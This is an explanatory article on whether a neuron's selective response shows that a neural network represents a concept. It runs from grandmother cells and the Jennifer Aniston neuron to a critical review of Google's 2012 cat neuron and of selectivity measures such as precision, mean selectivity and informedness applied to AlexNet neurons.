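# Whether a neuron's selective response shows that a neural network represents a concept

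## Neurons, unlabelled data and the inference in question

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many small computing elements, called neurons or units, whose settings come from training on data rather than from a programmer. Researchers who examine a trained network's neurons one at a time often find some that respond strongly to a single recognisable category, such as cat faces or favourable reviews. Researchers have long disputed whether such a response shows that the network represents cats or approval, and what evidence would show this. The dispute began with the study of brains. It is sharpest for networks that learn from unlabelled data, because their training examples are not marked with categories such as "cat".

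### What a neuron computes

A neuron takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function f:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The result, a, is the neuron's activation for that input. One common choice of f sets negative sums to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged; another maps every sum to a number between 0 and 1. An artificial neuron outputs only this single number, whereas a neuron in a brain emits electrical pulses, or spikes, which experimenters usually count.

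Neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer holds the input itself, which for an image means the brightness of its pixels, and each later layer computes its activations from those of the layer before. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018), in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, used nearly the simplest arrangement possible, with 500 input numbers, one hidden layer, and 10 or 50 output neurons. Large networks have dozens of hidden layers, and neurons in the later ones can respond to complex combinations of the features that earlier neurons detect. Many image networks also apply the same set of weights at different positions across the image, so researchers must decide whether to count each position as a separate neuron.

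Training starts from random weights. The training procedure measures the network's error on some examples as a single number, the loss, then changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats these steps many times.

### Learning without labels

With labelled data, the error is the difference between the network's output and the category name a person gave the example. Unlabelled data have no such names, so the target must come from the data themselves.

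One way to train a network without labels is to make it rebuild its input. An autoencoder receives an image and is trained to output the same image, and its loss is the sum of the squared differences between the original and rebuilt pixels. A large enough hidden layer could simply copy the image, so designers make that layer narrow or add a penalty when many of its neurons are active at once. The network can then do well only if its hidden activations capture patterns that recur across images.

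The other way, used to train today's language models, is to predict the next piece of text. The network reads a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next fragment. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the fragment that came next, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives a loss of 4.6. The text may well contain the word "cat", but nobody has marked which passages are about cats or which reviews are favourable.

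Neither loss specifies what any particular neuron should respond to. Researchers identify a neuron that responds to cats, such as the one Google researchers reported in 2012, after training, using test images that people have already sorted into cats and other things. The labels on those images supply the category, and the point at issue is how much of it was already in the network.

### Gnostic units, grandmother cells and Jennifer Aniston

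Gross (2002), in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"*, credits the first detailed proposal of concept neurons to the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski. In 1967 Konorski predicted that the brain contains "gnostic units", single neurons that respond to complex things such as faces, hands and emotional expressions. He was extrapolating from David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's finding that cells become more selective at successive stages of the visual system, and he supposed that this hierarchy continues until it reaches whole objects. He also knew of patients who had lost the ability to recognise faces after damage to one part of the cortex.

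The term "grandmother cell" comes from a story Jerry Lettvin told his students at MIT around 1969. In the story, a neurosurgeon finds some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother, whether she is seen from behind, upside down or in caricature. He removes all of these cells from the brain of Portnoy, the hero of Philip Roth's novel, whose mother dominates him. Afterwards Portnoy remembers the blintzes he ate but has no idea who cooked them. The surgeon then goes on to study grandmother cells.

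Textbooks mostly used the grandmother cell as a foil for ensemble coding, also called population coding. On that view, one neuron responds somewhat to wrinkles, another to white hair, and only the pattern across all of them identifies the grandmother. Gross and his colleagues found neurons in monkeys that fired selectively to faces and hands. But even the most selective face cells usually also fired, more weakly, to a variety of other faces, which fits an ensemble better than a detector for one individual.

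In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) reported something much closer to Lettvin's story. They recorded from eight epilepsy patients who had electrodes implanted to find the source of their seizures. In a screening session, each patient looked at roughly 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects. In a later session, the researchers showed three to eight variants of each picture that had made a neuron respond. One patient saw 87 pictures in this second session. A single neuron in this patient's hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory, fired to all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own, and not at all or only very weakly to the other 80, which included pictures of her with Brad Pitt. It averaged 4.85 spikes between 300 and 600 milliseconds after her picture appeared,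 and was otherwise almost silent. A neuron in another patient responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name, which have no visual feature in common.

A neuron that responds to only a few of the pictures shown might also respond to others that were not shown. A session lasted about half an hour, enough for about a hundred images, and Quian Quiroga and colleagues acknowledged that this covers only a tiny part of what a person can see. They also pointed out that finding an effective picture so quickly is a reason to doubt that each neuron responds to one thing only. If each neuron responded to just one of 10,000 things the patient could recognise, showing 88 pictures while recording from 42 neurons would produce a response in about one session in three.

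The recordings produced nearly eight responsive neurons per session, according to Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*. Even allowing for pictures chosen because they were likely to work, the gap is wide. This group, which included several of the original researchers, turned the argument into an estimate. Let p be the fraction of all recognisable things that make a neuron respond. If the neuron responds to k out of S pictures, and every value of p was equally likely beforehand, then Bayes' rule gives p the probability density

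(S + 1) · C(S, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(S − k)

where C(S, k) is the number of ways to choose k pictures from S. A single response in 100 pictures gives a curve that peaks at 1 per cent, a hundred times the figure for a neuron with one object in 10,000. Waydo and colleagues extended the calculation to neurons recorded together, including the ones that never responded, and averaged over 34 sessions. With their stricter definition of a response, the mean came out at 0.54 per cent. An adult recognises perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 distinct objects, so each neuron would respond to some 50 to 150 of them.

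That figure is uncertain, and Waydo and colleagues treat it as an upper bound. Many neurons near an electrode stay silent for the whole session and so are not counted. The pictures also showed people and places that the patients knew well, which may activate more neurons than unfamiliar ones would. The estimate also assumes that the cells help to identify objects. If they signal familiarity or recent exposure instead, each might respond to only one or a few of the several hundred items that the memory system is tracking.

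Sampling is less of a problem in artificial networks. Gale and colleagues point out that with a small dataset, an experimenter can run every pattern through the network and record every neuron's response. Nobody can test all possible photographs, so the claim that a neuron in an image network "responds only to cats" still covers only the images tried.

### Four claims about a cat neuron

Suppose a researcher finds a neuron in an image network whose activation is high for pictures of cats. To say that the network therefore "represents cats" may be to say very little. In machine learning, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, observe, people commonly call the activity of any hidden layer a representation of the input, whatever becomes of it afterwards. In a stricter sense, a network represents cats when it carries information about cats in a form that it uses as information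 about cats. On the way from the bare observation to the strict sense there are four claims of rising strength:

1. The neuron responds more to cats than to other things.
2. An observer can detect cats from the neuron's activation.
3. The network uses that activation when it deals with cats.
4. What the activation stands for is cats, and not something that accompanies them.

Each needs its own evidence. Neuroscientists have drawn a similar distinction. In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024) separate how a response relates to a feature of the world from whether anything downstream uses that response, and argue that different experiments bear on each.

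Showing that a neuron responds more to cats than to other things takes only a sorted set of images and a comparison of activations. The difference may not come from learning at all, however, so researchers also run the test on an untrained network with the same layout and random weights. The results so far depend on how strict a statistical threshold they use. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (2021) reports an average of 250 face-selective units among the 43,264 in one layer of such random networks. Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity…*, applied a far stricter threshold and found category-selective units in trained networks but not in untrained ones.

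A neuron can have a higher average activation for cat pictures and still be a poor detector of cats. Suppose its activation passes some cut-off for 90 per cent of cat pictures and 5 per cent of all others, and one picture in a hundred shows a cat. Among 1,000 pictures, the neuron will pass the cut-off for 9 cats and about 50 other things, so treating a high activation as the sign of a cat will be wrong about five times out of six. Pohl and colleagues measure how well a response indicates a feature by the share of the uncertainty about the feature that the response removes, which is the mutual information between the two divided by the entropy of the feature. The Aniston neuron did very well by this standard, at least within the 87 pictures it was tested on, because a single cut-off on its spike count separated the seven solo portraits of Aniston from everything else.

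**Use by the network.** An observer may be able to detect cats from an activation that the rest of the network ignores. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite a parallel from human vision. Researchers can decode an object's category from activity in many parts of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. The 2005 recordings could not show whether the brain used the Aniston neuron's response to identify her, because the patients only had to press a key to indicate whether a picture contained a human face, which does not require knowing whose face it is. The neuron was in the medial temporal lobe, and people who have lost parts of that region on both sides can generally still perceive images without difficulty, so the neuron's function, if it has one, may well be in memory.

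Ablation, the procedure Lettvin gave his surgeon, is the usual test of whether a network uses a neuron. The experimenter sets the neuron's activation to zero or another constant and checks what the network then does worse. If it gets worse at recognising cats and at nothing else, that is evidence that it uses the neuron. A null result is harder to interpret because other components may compensate for the loss, which Hu and colleagues note has happened in language models.

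A neuron that seems to respond to cats may instead respond to something that often appears with them, such as fur, pointed ears or, in photographs, sofas. It would look like a cat neuron on most collections of pictures, and the network might even rely on it to find cats. Pohl and colleagues illustrate the problem with apples. If an experimenter looks for a neural response to ripeness using a variety that turns red as it ripens, a response to redness will look exactly like a response to ripeness. The experimenter can separate the two by using a variety that can be ripe while still green. If colour is held fixed and the response no longer carries information about ripeness, it was a response to colour. Gale and colleagues imagine a network that has learned that blue sky implies tanks, because all its pictures of tanks had blue sky in them. They remark that telling a blue-sky neuron from a tank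 neuron would take careful thought about what data to test it on.

Better test pictures do not resolve every such case. People often see faces in electrical outlets, and Baker and colleagues ask how to interpret a brain area that responds to an outlet as it does to a face. If we go by correlation alone, the area responds correctly to a broader class, things that are either faces or outlets. We can call the response an error only if we assume that the area's task is to find faces. A cat neuron that responds to a fox raises the same difficulty, and philosophers disagree about what would resolve it.

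## How a network trained without labels came to have a cat neuron

In June 2012, a post on Google's blog, *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I* (Dean and Ng, 2012), announced the best-known cat neuron. It reported that a network trained on unlabeled stills from YouTube contained a neuron that "learned to respond strongly" to pictures of cats. Jeff Dean made a bolder claim in a New York Times story, *How Many Computers to Identify a Cat? 16,000* (Markoff, 2012): "It basically invented the concept of a cat."

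Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012) describe the research behind the announcement in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*. Their research was mostly about faces. They wanted to know whether a face detector could arise from unlabelled images alone. If it could, they reasoned, a baby might in principle learn to group faces together from seeing many of them, without instruction or reward. They found the cat neuron in a follow-up search of the same network.

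### The frames and the network

Le and colleagues took one 200-by-200-pixel colour frame from each of 10 million randomly chosen YouTube videos. To estimate how common faces were, they ran an existing face detector on 100,000 patches cut at random from the frames, and it flagged fewer than 3 per cent of them. They gave no estimate for cats, saying only that cats are quite common on YouTube.

The network was an autoencoder with nine layers, made by repeating a stage of three layers three times:

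- **Filtering.** Each neuron computes a weighted sum over a small window of its input, 18 by 18 pixels in the first stage.
- **Pooling.** Each neuron takes a 5-by-5 neighbourhood of filters, squares their outputs, adds the squares and takes the square root. It therefore gives a high output when any of its filters responds strongly.
- **Contrast normalisation.** The network subtracts from each output a weighted average of its neighbours and divides by their overall strength, so what it passes on is how far a neuron stands out from those around it.

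Training adjusted only the filters. Unlike many image networks, this one had separate weights for each position in the image, which helped bring the total to about a billion weights, compared with around 10 million in other large networks of the time. Training took three days on 1,000 machines.

### What training rewarded

For each stage, training looked for the weights that make the following sum as small as possible:

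Σᵢ ( ‖W₂W₁ᵀx⁽ⁱ⁾ − x⁽ⁱ⁾‖² + λ Σⱼ √(ε + Hⱼ(W₁ᵀx⁽ⁱ⁾)²) )

Here x⁽ⁱ⁾ is the i-th training image as a list of numbers or, in the second and third stages, the output of the stage below. W₁ holds the filter weights, so W₁ᵀx⁽ⁱ⁾ is the list of filter outputs. A second set of weights, W₂, reconstructs x⁽ⁱ⁾ from those outputs. The first term is the autoencoder's usual reconstruction error, which is small only if the filters preserve most of the information in x⁽ⁱ⁾.

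The second term penalizes activity. Hⱼ marks which filters belong to pool j, so the expression under the root adds up their squared outputs, and the root is essentially the pool's output. The small constant ε keeps the slope of the root finite when every filter in a pool outputs zero. The factor λ, which Le and colleagues set to 0.1, sets the weight of the penalty relative to the rebuilding error.

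Because of the square root, the penalty is lower when activity is concentrated in a few pools. Suppose four filters each output 1. If all four belong to one pool, the penalty is √4 = 2, but if they belong to four different pools, it is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4. Each pool's membership is fixed, so training can lower the penalty only by changing the filters, until those that tend to be active on the same images are in the same pool. Such filters might detect the same edge in slightly different positions. The pool's output then changes little when the edge moves, and three stages of this can produce neurons whose output changes little even when the image changes more.

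Nothing in the sum refers to cats, and Le and colleagues did not trace how the cat neuron formed, but a simpler system suggests how it could have. In *Emergence of Object-Selective Features in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, Coates, Karpathy and Ng grouped millions of small image patches into clusters of similar ones, used the centre of each cluster as a filter, and then pooled filters that resembled one another. They argue that a network learns a feature for an object only if the object appears often enough to be distinguished from random clutter and the network has enough features. With too few, the algorithm learns more common patterns instead of rare ones such as objects. Their system learned 150,000 features in its upper layer, and a handful of them were good detectors of faces, the most common object in their data.

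### How Le and colleagues found the neuron

After training the network, Le and colleagues assembled a labelled test set of 10,000 pictures of cat faces and 18,409 other pictures, which they call distractors. They recorded every neuron's activation on every image, placed 20 equally spaced thresholds between each neuron's lowest and highest activation, and counted how many images each threshold sorted correctly into cats and distractors. Each neuron's score was its accuracy at its best threshold, and the "cat neuron" was the neuron with the highest score. They did the same for faces and human bodies.

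For comparison, they ran the search on the same network before training and on 100,000 "linear filters". Each filter was a patch from the training images, which they compared directly with each test image.

| Accuracy on the test images | Faces | Human bodies | Cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering "no" every time | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Best neuron of the untrained network | 67.0% | 66.5% | 66.0% |
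| Best neuron of the first layer, after training | 71.0% | 67.2% | 67.1% |
| Best linear filter | 74.0% | 68.1% | 67.8% |
| Best neuron after training without contrast normalisation | 78.5% | 71.8% | 69.3% |
| Best neuron of the trained network | 81.7% | 76.8% | 74.6% |

In their text, Le and colleagues give slightly different figures for cats, 67.2 per cent for the linear filter and 74.8 per cent for the best neuron.

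The cat neuron was wrong about one test image in four. Always answering "no" would be wrong for about 35 per cent of them, so the neuron reduced that error rate by a little over a quarter, while the face neuron reduced it by nearly half. Accuracy also doesn't show what kind of mistakes the neuron made. A neuron that picked out 28 per cent of the cats and none of the distractors would score 74.6 per cent, and so would one that picked out every cat along with 39 per cent of the distractors. Better measures of selectivity distinguish these two cases.

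Still, the trained network did clearly better than anything Le and colleagues compared it with. Ordinary deep autoencoders scored 67.5 and 68.3 per cent on cats, about the same as the best template. Training on unlabelled images was therefore not enough, and the network's design mattered a good deal. Contrast normalisation, which involves no learning, raised the cat neuron's score by more than five percentage points.

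In *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013), a Stanford group that again included Ng, reproduced the result on far cheaper hardware. They trained a similar network of 1.8 billion weights on 10 million YouTube thumbnails, and its best neurons reached 88.2 per cent on faces and 73.0 per cent on cats. To their surprise, a network about six times as large did worse, with 86.5 and 69.4 per cent. Training all the stages together lowered the loss but did not improve the results, so a network can evidently get better at its training task without its best neurons becoming more selective for cats.

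### Training without faces

Le and colleagues also tested whether the face neuron depended on faces in the training data. They removed every frame in which a face detector found a face and trained the network again. The best neuron's accuracy on faces fell from 81.7 to 72.5 per cent, slightly below the best linear filter.

This is good evidence that the face neuron owed most of its accuracy to faces in the training data, rather than to the layout of the network or to photographs in general. The removed faces were also much like the ones in the test. Huang, Ramesh and colleagues report in *Labeled Faces in the Wild* that they too used a detector from OpenCV, a free software library, to collect the faces later used in the test. The control is imperfect, since a frame with a face in it usually also shows hair, shoulders and clothes, and these were removed too. With those frames gone, the best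 neuron still beat the untrained network by 5.5 points. Faces that the detector missed may explain that, or the neuron may have responded to something else that distinguished the two sets of test pictures.

Le and colleagues report no such control for cats, though a cat-head detector may have been available. The cat pictures came from *Cat Head Detection* (2008), by Zhang, Sun and Tang, who had collected them to build such a detector. Without the control, it is unclear how far the cat neuron depended on cats in the training data. Its lead over the untrained network was 8.6 points, and the face result shows that a network can gain more than half of that on a category almost entirely removed from its training data. Training on dogs or people's faces might have produced part of the cat neuron's response.

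### Did the network learn the concept of a cat?

Le and colleagues conclude that the network "learns" the concepts of faces, cat faces and human bodies. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that they obtained neurons that "function as detectors" for these things. This is a weaker claim, because it leaves open whether the network uses the neuron's activation.

The stronger wording has remained common. For example, *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning* (2025) describes a method that labels each neuron in an image network with a word, finds the neuron that best matches a word such as "rug", and then chooses whichever of several images activates that neuron most. The paper calls such neurons responsible for encoding the concept.

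Dean also told Markoff that other neurons probably responded to cats seen from the side, which fits poorly with the idea that the network invented a single concept of a cat. If so, the cat neuron responded to cat faces seen from the front, and whatever the network had learned about cats in general was spread over several neurons. The test could not have shown this, because most of the cats in Zhang and colleagues' pictures face the camera.

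Le and colleagues picked both the neuron and its threshold using the same images on which they reported its accuracy. This usually inflates a score, because the best of many candidates scores well partly by luck. The inflation was probably small here. When Coates, Huval and colleagues ran the same kind of search on an untrained network, the best neuron scored 64.8 per cent on cats, barely above the 64.7 per cent for guessing. Le and colleagues also chose their linear filters this way, so the comparison between the neuron and the filters is fair.

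A more serious problem is that the search finds whichever neuron best separates two sets of pictures, whatever the reason. The face and cat pictures came from different sources than the distractors, which were random pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs of objects. The faces were news photographs that Huang and colleagues had cropped around each detected face and scaled to a standard size, so most of the faces are centred and about the same size. Where a crop ran past the edge of the photograph, the gap was filled with black. The cats came mainly from the photo-sharing site Flickr. A neuron that responded to any large, symmetrical shape in the middle of a picture might do well on both tests.

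Networks can tell image datasets apart. In 2011 Torralba and Efros trained a classifier to name which of 12 datasets an image came from. *Name that manufacturer* (2020) reports that it was right 39 per cent of the time, against 8 per cent by chance. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) reports 84.7 per cent for a modern network and three large web datasets. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) describes how researchers now use the same test to look for bias in brain scans and text. The differences between datasets can have nothing to do with the subject of the pictures. In *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024), a network classified photographs from a face-recognition dataset far better than chance from only a 20-by-20-pixel patch of the top left corner, which contained no face.

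Unlike Le and colleagues' network, these networks were trained to tell the pictures apart, so the comparison shows only that such differences exist and that a network can learn to detect them. Other evidence suggests that framing is not the whole explanation. For human bodies, Le and colleagues took both sets of pictures from a single dataset, and the best neuron beat the best linear filter by 8.7 points, a wider margin than for faces or cats. Pictures with people in them may still differ in layout from pictures without, but not because the two sets came from different collections.

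Coates, Karpathy and Ng provide better evidence for faces, but report no comparable result for cats. They trained on 57 million patches cut from YouTube thumbnails at random positions and scales, and they estimate that far fewer than one in a thousand contained a well-framed face. Their test set included randomly shifted and rescaled copies of the faces. One of their pooled features responded strongly to a set of unlabelled YouTube patches, virtually all of them faces, in many sizes and positions. Those patches all came from one source, so a difference between collections cannot explain what they had in common. They conclude that good framing in the training images does not explain why features become selective for objects.

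Le and colleagues tested whether the face neuron kept responding when a face changed in appearance. They shifted and rescaled 10 face pictures, and used 10 sequences from another database, each showing a head turning away from the camera. The neuron's average response stayed strong across changes of size and angle. This suggests that it was not matching one fixed template, and the turning heads did not come from the collection they had used to select the neuron. But 10 faces are very few, and they did not put other objects through the same changes, so the test shows that the response was stable but does not show that it was specific to faces. They report no such test of the cat neuron.

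Le and colleagues did not switch off any neurons, so these experiments do not show that the network used the cat neuron for anything. It is also unclear how the network could have used it during unlabelled training. The best neurons were in the highest layer. The filters of the last stage help to rebuild that stage's input, but its pooled and normalised outputs do not feed into any later layer. If the cat neuron was one of those outputs, switching it off would have changed nothing else in the network.

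In a later experiment, Le and colleagues added a classifier that read the top layer, and trained it with labels to sort images into ImageNet's roughly 22,000 categories. The network reached 15.8 per cent accuracy, up from the previous best of 9.3 per cent. The same network reached 13.6 per cent when it started from random weights and was trained on labelled images alone. Training first on unlabelled images therefore added 2.2 points, though Dean and Ng credited unlabelled data with the 70 per cent relative improvement over the previous best. With about 10,000 categories, the same step added 3.1 points, from 16.1 to 19.2 per cent.

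That gain is evidence that unlabelled training produced something useful for recognising objects, but it is a result for the whole network, and the cat neuron may have contributed nothing to it. The unlabelled images for this experiment included ImageNet pictures as well as YouTube frames, and the labelled training then adjusted the weights of every layer, so the classifier may not have contained the same neuron. Le and colleagues could have looked for a cat neuron in the finished classifier and checked whether switching it off reduced accuracy more on ImageNet's cat categories than on the others, but they report no such test.

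## Measuring how selective a neuron is

Accuracy, the score Le and colleagues used, does not distinguish missed cats from false alarms. Other measures do, but they can give very different scores for the same neuron. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, compared several of these measures on AlexNet, an image network trained on labelled photographs to sort ImageNet pictures into 1,000 categories. They ran about 1.3 million of these photographs through the network, kept the 721,536 it classified correctly, and examined the responses of 5,210 neurons in its last three hidden layers, conv5, fc6 and fc7.

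The main example is neuron 1199 in layer fc6, written fc6.1199. The photographs included 1,241 of Monarch butterflies. By some measures, this neuron is an excellent Monarch detector.

### Five measures applied to one neuron

The simplest measure looks only at the images that activate a neuron most strongly:

precision = (images of the category among the top 60) / 60

The precision measure comes from Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014). In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, they showed paid raters each neuron's top 60 images and asked them to name a common theme and mark the images that did not fit. Precision is the share of images that did fit. Their tally of what neurons responded to included only neurons with a precision above 75 per cent, about 60 per cent of the neurons in each layer. Gale and colleagues used ImageNet's categories instead of raters. For the neuron fc6.1199,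 59 of the top 60 images were Monarchs, a precision of 0.98.

Precision depends only on the 60 images that activate the neuron most strongly. The 59 Monarchs among them are less than 5 per cent of all the Monarchs in the test, and the other 1,182 could have produced any weaker activation without changing the score. In fact, their activations were spread over the neuron's whole range, and 72 of them were zero.

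Class-conditional mean selectivity uses all the images. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted it from neuroscience:

mean selectivity = (μ_A − μ_¬A) / (μ_A + μ_¬A)

Here μ_A is the neuron's mean activation for the category with the highest mean, and μ_¬A is its mean activation for all other images. If activations are never negative, the result lies between 0 (the same mean for every category) and 1 (no response outside the category). Neuron fc6.1199 scores about 0.92, so its mean activation for Monarchs is about 24 times its mean for other images.

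Two averages cannot show how far the activations overlap. Gale and colleagues demonstrated this with artificial data. A neuron that responds to a single image of a category and nothing else scores a perfect 1, while a neuron that responds strongly to everything, but slightly more to one category, scores 0.06, even though the images that activate it most all belong to that category. Morcos and colleagues themselves noted that a neuron with a little information about every category would score low.

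A neuron can easily get a high score if it is usually inactive, as fc6.1199 is for 83 per cent of the images. Its mean activation for "everything else" is then close to zero, so several unrelated categories can score highly. Neuron fc7.0 scores 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, yet the most common category among the images that activate it most strongly is orangutans. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) kept the measure in *Selectivity considered harmful* partly because it is differentiable, so training can raise or lower it.

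Strict localist selectivity requires the two sets of activations not to overlap at all:

min activation within A − max activation outside A > 0

In their 2018 experiments with small networks, Gale and colleagues required a gap of at least 0.05. A neuron fails if a single image in the category activates it too weakly or a single image outside the category activates it too strongly, even if it separates the remaining images perfectly. None of the AlexNet neurons passed.

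Recall at perfect precision turns this pass-or-fail test into a score:

recall at perfect precision = (members of A ranked above the strongest outsider) / (all members of A)

A score of 1 means the neuron is strictly localist. The highest score in AlexNet was 0.08, for fc7.255, which also responds to Monarchs. This score means that at least one picture of something else activated the neuron more strongly than 92 per cent of the Monarch pictures did. The order of the pictures below the highest-ranked non-Monarch does not affect the score, and testing more non-Monarchs can lower it but never raise it.

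The last measure, informedness, requires a threshold, above which the neuron counts as signalling the category:

informedness = recall + specificity − 1

Informedness is recall plus specificity minus one. Recall is the share of the category's images above the threshold, and specificity is the share of all other images at or below it. Powers (2020), in *Evaluation*, favours informedness because guessing scores zero on it, however common the category is. Gale and colleagues tried every threshold and category for each neuron and kept the highest score. Neuron fc6.1199 scored 0.82, and the highest score of any neuron, 0.91, was again for a Monarch neuron. Informedness does not depend on how many images belong to the category, so it does not measure how often an image above the threshold belongs to the category.

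### Results across the layers

The table lists the highest-scoring neurons in each layer on two of the measures. Precision here is calculated over the top 100 images rather than the top 60.

| Layer | Highest mean selectivity | Precision of that neuron | Highest precision | Mean selectivity of that neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv5 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| fc6 | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
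| fc7 | 0.94 | 0.11 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Output | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The two measures agree in the output layer, where training assigned one neuron to each category, but often disagree in the hidden layers. For the fc6 neuron with the highest mean selectivity, only one of its top 100 images belonged to its category. In fc7, 1,487 of the 2,239 neurons examined had a mean selectivity above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. Across all the neurons, the correlation between the two measures was 0.38, and neither correlated above 0.15 with informedness.

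Gale and colleagues then studied two newer networks, GoogLeNet and VGG-16, focusing on neurons that network dissection, an automatic labelling method, had identified as bus detectors. They took the highest-rated bus neuron from each of three trained versions and tested it on 100,000 pictures, including 300 of buses. The 100 pictures that activated each neuron most strongly included no pictures of buses for one neuron, 27 for another and 53 for the third.

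They conclude that networks of this kind do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers. They accept that what counts as an object detector is partly a matter of choice, and suggest it might seem reasonable to require that, at some threshold, a detector have more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms.

### How rarity produces false alarms

Their most striking evidence is that, at the best threshold for fc6.1199, more than 99 per cent of the images that activate it are not Monarchs. The equivalent figure was at least 96 per cent for every neuron they examined. They call this the false alarm rate, but elsewhere they define that term as the share of non-Monarchs that pass the threshold. Their own counts show that the two quantities are very different.

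| Threshold for fc6.1199 | Monarchs above it | Other images above it | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 60 images | 59 | 1 | 2% |
| Best informedness (0.82) | at most 1,169 | at most about 88,000 | at most 98.7% |
| Any activation above zero | 1,169 | 123,633 | 99.1% |

The limits in the middle row follow from the 72 Monarch images with zero activation. Recall cannot exceed 1,169 out of 1,241, or 94.2 per cent, so at an informedness of 0.82, at most 12.2 per cent of the other images can pass the threshold. The published figure of more than 99 per cent is therefore slightly too high for this threshold, though it is correct for the lowest possible one. The same calculation gives at most about 98 per cent for the neuron with an informedness of 0.91.

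The difference between 12 per cent and nearly 99 per cent comes from the rarity of Monarchs. Powers gives the relationship:

precision = recall / (recall + c × false positive rate)

The false positive rate is one minus specificity, and c is the number of other images for each image of the category, which is 580 in this test. Precision here means the share of all alarms that are correct, not only of the top 60. If the test had contained as many Monarchs as other images, c would be 1, and at least 88 per cent of the same neuron's alarms would have been correct.

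The choice of test images can therefore make the same neuron look like a good detector or a bad one. A hypothetical neuron might pass its threshold for 75 per cent of cat pictures and 25 per cent of all others. If 2 per cent of the test pictures show cats, about 6 per cent of the pictures that push the neuron past its threshold will be of cats. With the mixture Le and colleagues used, which was 35 per cent cats, the figure would be 62 per cent.

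Researchers who defend single-neuron interpretation have described similar neurons much more favourably. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) examines a network that had learned to recognise scenes such as airfields and runways, without any labels for the objects in them. One neuron, number 150, distinguished ImageNet's two categories of aeroplane from its other 998 categories with a balanced accuracy of 85.6 per cent. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity, so this corresponds to an informedness of 0.71, lower than that of fc6.1199. If recall and specificity were both 85.6 per cent and all categories were the same size, about 99 per cent of the images the neuron picked out as aeroplanes would come from other categories.

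A high share of false alarms is therefore weak evidence that a neuron is a poor detector. With Monarchs this rare, even if a neuron had 99 per cent recall and 99 per cent specificity, 85 per cent of its alarms would be false. The suggested standard requires more hits than false alarms, so a neuron would need to reject more than 99.8 per cent of the other images. That would be reasonable if some other part of the network had to identify Monarchs from this neuron alone, but the next layer receives input from thousands of neurons and can combine many pieces of weak evidence.

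fc6.1199 provides a fair amount of such evidence. At its best threshold, an alarm raises the odds of a Monarch from 1 in 580 to at least about 1 in 75. Pohl and colleagues' measure, the share of uncertainty that a response removes, can also be worked out from the counts. Merely knowing whether the neuron is active or silent removes about a fifth of the uncertainty about whether a picture shows a Monarch.

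The rest of the evidence against object detectors does not depend on the false alarm share. Even the best neuron responded more strongly to at least one non-Monarch picture than to 92 per cent of the Monarchs, and fc6.1199 did not respond at all to 6 per cent of them. These results support the conclusion that no single hidden neuron Gale and colleagues examined reliably identifies a category by itself, but they do not show that the neurons carry little information about categories. Gale and colleagues' explanation is that fc6.1199 responds to some unknown feature that is more common in pictures of Monarchs than in others, which would make it informative about Monarchs but unreliable for identifying them.

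### Which measures cope with rare categories

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 measures by corrupting the labels. One test removed half of a concept's labels at random, and the other doubled the number of labels by adding wrong ones at random. A useful measure should give a lower score in both tests, because the corrupted labels describe the neuron less well.

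When Oikarinen and colleagues added wrong labels, the share of a neuron's strongest inputs labeled with the concept never fell, because the correct labels were still there. This share is usually called precision, but they call it "recall" because they treat the label as a prediction of the neuron's activation rather than the reverse. Precision among the top 60 inputs also cannot show that "Monarch" describes fc6.1199 better than "insect" or "animal" does, because any input that shows a monarch also shows an insect and an animal.

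Differences between mean activations often failed the other test, and so did the version of balanced accuracy that corresponds to informedness. Suppose a neuron passed its threshold for all 1,241 Monarchs and nothing else. If half of the Monarchs lost their labels, recall would stay at 100 per cent. Specificity would fall only to 99.9 per cent, because the 620 or so unlabelled Monarchs, now counted as errors, are very few among 720,000 images. Informedness would hardly change, although the label would now cover only half of the images that activated the neuron. Oikarinen and colleagues found that such failures occurred mainly with rare concepts.

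Five measures passed both tests: the correlation between activation and label, cosine similarity, the F1-score, intersection over union, and the area under the curve that plots precision against recall at every threshold. The F1-score and intersection over union each combine precision and recall at one threshold. Correlation also did best at identifying the right concept for neurons whose function was already known, such as those in an output layer.

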